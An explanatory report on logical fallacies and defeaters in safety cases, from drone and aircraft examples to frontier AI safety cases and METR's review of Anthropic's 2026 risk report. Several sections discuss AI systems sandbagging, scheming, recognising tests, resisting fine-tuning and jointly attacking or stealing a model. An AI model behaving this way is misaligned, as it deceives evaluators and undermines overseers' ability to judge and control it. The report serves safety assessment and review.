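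Rushby accepts that people must judge the premises, and proposes a way to help them. Each premise has a switch, called a defeater, and holds only while the switch is off. From "Tweety is a bird" and "birds can fly", the computer concludes that Tweety can fly. A reviewer who remembers penguins can turn on the defeater for "birds can fly" and see which conclusions no longer follow. In a safety case with thousands of pages, this could show how much depends on one doubtful test, though the reviewer still has to notice that the test is doubtful.

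### From fallacies to defeaters

Outside Rushby's software, a defeater is any doubt or objection that, if true, would weaken or overturn a claim in a safety case. In Gohar and colleagues' example of a small drone, the claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The argument for the claim may contain no fallacy, and a reviewer finds the defeater by knowing about battery monitors.

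Gohar and colleagues sort defeaters into seven categories, and logical fallacies are only one of them. The other six are:

- *Contextual*: conditions in use differ from those assumed, as when a pilot miscalculates the length of a flight.
- *Evidence validity*: the data or tests are unreliable or incomplete.
- *Requirements*: a safety requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent with another.
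- *Structural*: the design has a weakness, such as no backup transmitter.
- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately interferes with the system, for instance by jamming its signals.
- *Uncertainty*: the system's behaviour involves randomness or gaps in knowledge, including dangers nobody has foreseen.

They drew these from six safety arguments in ten papers, including some of their own work on drones. They then tried the scheme on a safety case they were developing for a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies to future work. The scheme is broader than the 33 fallacies, but there is no better evidence that it helps reviewers.

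The labels also seem hard to apply, even in the paper's own examples. It illustrates the gambler's fallacy with someone who calls a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. The gambler's fallacy is the assumption that independent events even out, and nobody in the example assumes that. A hundred clean flights are evidence of safety, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, so "insufficient sample size" would be a better label.

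Language models can now produce many objections to a safety case, so the quality of the objections matters more than the number. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, car engineering and computing, using prompts that expressed established review criteria as logical rules. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too generic to act on. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

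Those four models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what a model could do now. The scores measured coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A more direct test would be to plant known fallacies in sound safety cases and count how many a model finds and how many it reports that aren't there. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, a 2026 paper, addresses the related problem of grading the objections that models generate.

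### Missing hazards and confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases worry more about what the writers never looked for than about faulty inferences. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discussed confirmation bias in a 2011 article on safety cases that Yuan and colleagues cite. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe has an obvious reason to look for evidence that it is.

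A Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaked fuel caught fire in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and Yuan and Kelly reconstruct the safety argument it criticised. The aircraft's safety case listed fuel leakage as a hazard. Its writers used past service data to estimate the probability at between one in a million and one in ten million, and classed the hazard as "improbable".

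Haddon-Cave found several problems with relying on the aircraft's past record. The incident database might not have captured every minor leak, and maintenance staff thought leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent than the data suggested. The RAF had also modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling, which made its past record a doubtful guide.

A reviewer with the 2006 list could have raised most of these points. "Unrepresentative sample" fits the incomplete database and the modified aircraft, and "ignoring available counter-evidence" fits the maintenance staff's estimate. But the reviewer would have had to talk to the maintenance staff or read about the modifications, because the wording of the argument would not have revealed the estimate or the modifications.

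Missing hazards are even harder to detect. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Because braking in the air would be dangerous, the designers had made the braking system operate only when both main wheels were down, but a crosswind had tilted the plane onto one wheel. Yuan and Kelly describe the cause as an undiscovered hazard that led to a specification error.

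An argument that the brakes met their specification could have been flawless, but the premise that the engineers had found all the hazards would have been the weak point. Graydon notes that most safety arguments infer that the team has controlled all hazards because it searched adequately for hazards and controlled those it found. Rewriting the premise as "the team identified every hazard" makes the inference valid, but the premise itself is then open to doubt.

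The entry on arguing from ignorance would help a reviewer if the writer had cited no search, but not if the writer had cited a competent one that overlooked one-wheel landings. The reviewer could then have checked the argument against all 33 fallacies and found nothing wrong. Confirmation bias is similarly hard to detect from the argument, since a biased search may turn up only evidence that supports the claim.

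### Asking questions instead

Yuan and Kelly prefer to attach critical questions to common patterns of argument. They describe ten such patterns. For the argument that a system is safe because engineers have addressed all its identified hazards, the questions include:

1. How complete is the list of hazards?
2. How accurate is each one?
3. Are the controls adequate?

Reviewers ask these questions every time, whether or not they suspect a fallacy. The completeness question would have been the right one to ask about the A320, but a reviewer could have asked it and still not thought of a crosswind.

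The patterns also help writers. Yuan and Kelly's template for dividing a system into functions has a line for the premise that the functions don't interact hazardously. A writer who follows it must state and defend that premise, so a fallacy of composition is less likely to reach the reviewer. The patterns are limited because an argument may not follow any of the ten. Yuan and Kelly suggest that the right questions might have prevented the Nimrod accident, but they matched their questions to criticisms that Haddon-Cave had already made.

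Holloway, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later took a different approach with Wasson in *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (2021). They have the reviewer break a safety case into single steps and ask whether each step's syntax is proper, its premises are acceptable (both believable and relevant), its reasoning is acceptable, and the reviewer is justified in accepting its conclusion, given the level of confidence required. The reviewer then puts the steps back together and checks that every path ends in premises that the reviewer believes.

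These questions are close to Damer's standards of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, which Holloway and his co-authors had abandoned as a way to sort fallacies. Returning to them makes sense because a reviewer can ask whether a premise is relevant without knowing that anything is wrong with it, but has to find an error before classifying it as one of relevance.

For the pump, asking the second question would expose a bench trial that used a different model of valve, and asking the fourth would expose a thousand runs without an overdose offered as proof of a one-in-a-million overdose rate. A reviewer can catch both mistakes without knowing their names. A list of fallacies may still help with unfamiliar errors, because someone who has never heard of equivocation might not notice when a word changes meaning within an argument.

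Holloway and Wasson phrased their guidance as questions partly because they suspected that a list of criteria would encourage a "checklist mentality", though they admit they have no empirical basis for this. They say the method is ready for a trial in a suitable case study, but do not claim that anyone has used it on a real project.

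## Fallacies in safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the available arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes that developers write the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides.

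Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind has written a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Anthropic published the first of a series of risk reports in February 2026 and another in August. These serve the same purpose as a safety case, since Anthropic uses them to argue from evidence that the risk is low.

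Outside review is still patchy. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not requested an outside review of the August report, although it had the power to.

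The 2006 list seems to have had little influence on work on frontier AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues do not cite it, and Gohar and colleagues, who adopted its terms, were writing about drones and similar machines. The matches below between AI safety arguments and fallacies on the list are this report's own.

### An inability argument, premise by premise

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it is incapable of causing the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues break it into six premises. Suppose a developer uses them to argue that its new model could not break into the company's servers and steal a more powerful model. A red team, playing the attacker, designs proxy tasks that safely stand in for the real break-in. The developer then gives the model extra training, called fine-tuning, on human solutions to such tasks.

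| Premise | The developer's support |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified the strategies that could cause the harm | The model would exploit a flaw in the login system |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies | The tasks ask it to find login flaws in a mock network |
| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | It solved 0 of 200 |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the skill | Fine-tuning is the standard method |
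| The model will remain incapable while in use | The developer will test it again in a year |
| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as users and the model would be | The team has years of experience |

A reviewer following the 2006 procedure would look for circularity first. The developer would be arguing in a circle if it trusted fine-tuning only because the fine-tuned model still failed, as a model without the skill would. Its definition of "dangerous capability" would be circular if the term just meant passing the proxy tasks.

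Developers often have plenty of evidence that a model refuses harmful requests, but this doesn't show that the model is unable to carry them out, and further training may remove the refusals. In one of the sample arguments in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it, and support this by saying that training makes it refuse in the scenarios tested. This is an irrelevant premise on the 2006 list. The evidence is relevant to a claim about how the unmodified system behaves.

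Justifying fine-tuning as "the standard method" is an appeal to common practice. Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for inability arguments, but add that researchers do not understand its assumptions well. A developer may also appeal to its own rules. Lee and colleagues describe the pattern: the system follows our safety framework, and no system that follows it poses an unacceptable risk. The whole argument depends on the second premise, and Buhl and colleagues rightly say that a safety case has to justify the framework as well as show compliance with it.

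The statistics are weaker than a score of zero suggests. By the same calculation as for the pump trials, 0 successes in 200 independent tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, and the model might get many more than 200 chances once in use. The probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one break-in. Clymer and colleagues use the same calculation for the risk from many AI systems acting separately, then reject it as too simple, partly because a developer that notices a failed attempt can respond before the next one. This objection is fair if the developer can show that it would notice failed attempts.

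In a safety case sketched only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set a much harder target, an annual probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No practical number of proxy tasks could support that figure without other evidence.

The promise to test again in a year does not show that the model will remain incapable until then, because users may build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, plan and retry. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, plus some further training, and must write a new safety case once progress exceeds that buffer. The red team's experience also provides incomplete support, because the developer has not described the attackers to whom it compares the team.

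The last check is for equivocation, which is shifting between two meanings of the same words. "The model cannot find login flaws" may mean that it found none in the tests, or that it could find none in any realistic setting. The developer needs to show the second but has evidence for the first.

### When a clean test counts as evidence

A developer that says "Our tests found no dangerous capability" is arguing from ignorance if it only asked the model to attempt the tasks and recorded its failures. The developer avoids this fallacy if it can meet Dowden's condition by showing that the tests would probably have revealed the capability if the model had it.

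Clymer and colleagues list several ways in which fine-tuning could miss a capability. The model may solve the task by a method that the human demonstrations do not contain. The training may go wrong, or use too few or too similar examples. A sufficiently advanced model might deliberately resist the training. A developer could check for some of these failures by taking a model known to have the capability, training it to hide that capability, and seeing whether the fine-tuning brings it back. If it does not, the score of 0 out of 200 is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

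The developer can also test easier versions of the task. A model that cannot follow written instructions for exploiting a known flaw is unlikely to discover a new one. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between a model's abilities and those the dangerous task requires a margin of safety, and cite GPT-2, an early, weak language model, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. With a large margin, modest gains from scaffolding or imperfect fine-tuning would not overturn the conclusion. The failure to find a dangerous capability is then part of a search that could have found one, so the reasoning is no longer an argument from ignorance.

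Even a thorough search of the mock network may not show what the model could do to the company's real systems. The mock network is a simplified version of those systems, so the developer commits the fallacy of oversimplification unless it shows that the two correspond. The developer infers from the model's failure on the proxy that it would also fail in reality, so the proxy must test an ability the model would *need* to succeed in reality. For example, a model that cannot find login flaws might still persuade an employee to reveal a password.

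*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies the same kind of gap in an argument that a model cannot cause harm by scheming if it lacks stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). The argument does not establish that every route to harm requires both. The full safety case fixes this by examining the routes separately and adding safeguards.

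Unrepresentative sampling can occur even when the mock network closely resembles the real one. For example, all 200 tasks may use the same programming language, prompt and basic scaffolding. Adding more tasks of that kind would tighten the 1.5% bound, but the bound still wouldn't apply to a user with better tools. The developer should vary the tools and prompts, and let outsiders design some of the tasks.

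Google DeepMind's scheming case drew objections of both kinds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes three counter-cases, which the reviewers wrote to challenge the most important parts of the argument. In one, they argue that the tests of situational awareness were narrow and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. They also object that Google DeepMind offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The 2006 entry does not require proof, but the first two objections bear directly on whether the search was exhaustive enough.

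Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who approach AI from the older field of safety engineering, think better tests alone would not solve the problem. In their view, AI developers tend to call a system safe because they cannot find problems with it just before release. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but an aircraft can get through testing without crashing and still be unsafe, so they also argue from decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm.

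Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries. This justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods that produced that record. Gaining credit this way is called the association fallacy in the 2006 list.

The earlier papers contain a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework for deciding whether to continue training, and they call for continuous monitoring after release. Buhl and colleagues note that some industries start a safety case before development and update it throughout a system's life. Lee and colleagues add that AI developers rely so heavily on testing partly because they discover many of a model's capabilities after training, whereas aircraft engineers specify what a part should do before they build it.

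That explains the reliance on tests but does not make them stronger. Developers can still reduce risk during training, and Feakins and colleagues suggest changing training methods to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A record of what the developer removed from the training data, and how well that worked, would support an inability claim with evidence that does not come only from the final tests.

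### Safe layers and safe systems

Lee and colleagues supply a good test for fallacious composition. They describe an AI system that evaluates documents and has four layers of protection:

- *Policy*: the organisation has classified the system's risk and approved its use.
- *Testing*: the system passed fairness and robustness tests with a success rate above 95%.
- *Control*: only approved users can change the model's parameters.
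- *Monitoring*: staff detect and log incidents, or drift in the model's behaviour, within 24 hours.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the system is acceptable and safe because it passed all four layers. Unlike the whole-airspace study, their example avoids the plain form of the fallacy because it includes a premise about how the parts fit together, that someone has verified "all interfaces between layers". But they list evidence for each layer and none for the interfaces, so the premise is unsupported. In a shorter version elsewhere in the paper, they omit the premise and say only that each layer meets its criteria independently and that together the layers ensure safety.

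The missing evidence matters because the layers affect one another. Suppose an approved user changes the model's parameters on Monday morning. The control layer has worked correctly, but the test results now apply to a model that is no longer in use. The monitoring staff log the change in behaviour on Tuesday morning, within their 24-hour limit, so every layer has met its criteria even though the system has misjudged documents for a day. To repair the argument, the organisation could require new tests after every change and keep the old model running until the new one passes.

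Lee and colleagues intended the example to illustrate deductive reasoning, not to serve as a finished safety case. They also say that deduction is rarely enough for AI and that developers must consider interactions between the model, its tools and its governance, but their example does not follow this advice.

Clymer and colleagues assess interactions in a separate step. The developer first assesses whether each small group of AI systems could cause a catastrophe alone, and then looks for harms that many groups could cause more easily together. A thousand systems might attack at once, before the developer can respond to the first. They might pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone, or pass a malicious prompt from one to another like a computer virus.

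A developer following this framework cannot conclude that the whole is safe just because its parts are, and it may struggle to assess the parts together. Clymer and colleagues concede that testing thousands of systems together may be impractical. They suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of cooperating systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The developer would then have to justify any extrapolation beyond the largest group it tested.

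### Anthropic's February 2026 report

The section on automated research and development in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a model able to do research without people could speed up dangerous technologies or upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic rated this risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, because it judged the model far from able to automate such research fully. It focused on AI research, the field it understood best, and treated automation there as an early sign of automation elsewhere.

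Anthropic had a sensible reason to look beyond its usual tests of autonomous work. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of them, so they could no longer show how far the model was from the danger level. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%. That answer is too vague to support a claim of "very low", and METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%.

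METR rated the small sample, the most obvious fault, a minor issue. Even if a thousand employees had answered the same question, the probability could still have been anywhere between 0% and 50%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which is arguing from ignorance on a small scale. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

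Following up was reasonable, since people misread survey questions. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it had no similar chance to catch anyone who misread the question and answered too low. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

There is a larger gap between the survey and the conclusion, because even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, it might speed up research enough to be dangerous. METR describes a company in which AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Treating full automation and low risk as the only possibilities is a false dichotomy. By August, a case between the two was more than hypothetical. Benzinga (2026) reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* that, according to Anthropic,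 AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic used AI research as an early sign for other fields without explicitly arguing for the comparison, so in that sense the comparison is unjustified. METR thought it was probably correct, and asked for evidence comparing the progress of automation in different sciences.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field. This evidence supported the claim better than Anthropic's reasoning, which had supported it poorly.

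Relying on the absence of reports is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on what METR wanted to rule out. If the model could fully automate a science, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so, but a company whose private research had merely become much faster might have said nothing.

### Evidence that the model or its developer could distort

Greenwell and colleagues set deception aside. That decision is harder to defend for AI because a model, unlike an infusion pump, might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

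"Unrepresentative sample" is the closest entry on the list, because the model would behave differently in tests than in use. Varying the tests may not help, because a model that can recognise one kind of test may recognise the others. Fine-tuning is more promising because it trains the model to perform the task instead of relying on it to try, although Clymer and colleagues warn that an advanced model might also resist fine-tuning.

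The list can still expose one bad answer to this problem. A developer may argue that its model is not sandbagging because it lacks the necessary stealth and situational awareness, and cite the model's low scores on tests of those abilities. But a model with both abilities might fail the tests on purpose. The scores are good evidence only if the model is not sandbagging, so the argument is circular. The developer needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as its performance after fine-tuning or findings from examining its internal workings.

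Wishful thinking, which the list also leaves out, can affect how a developer gathers its evidence. According to METR, the staff survey's title and opening statement indicated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. In the key table, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

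None of this shows that Anthropic's staff reasoned wishfully, but a reviewer with only the published argument could not have checked. METR learned the wording of the questions because Anthropic shared them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review, though it neither used the veto nor removed anything. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

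Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators should pay outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and should read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The proposal would at least give someone a reason to look for evidence that a hopeful developer might miss. The experts would still need access to the model and to the raw results, including the survey answers that the developer had asked its staff to reconsider.
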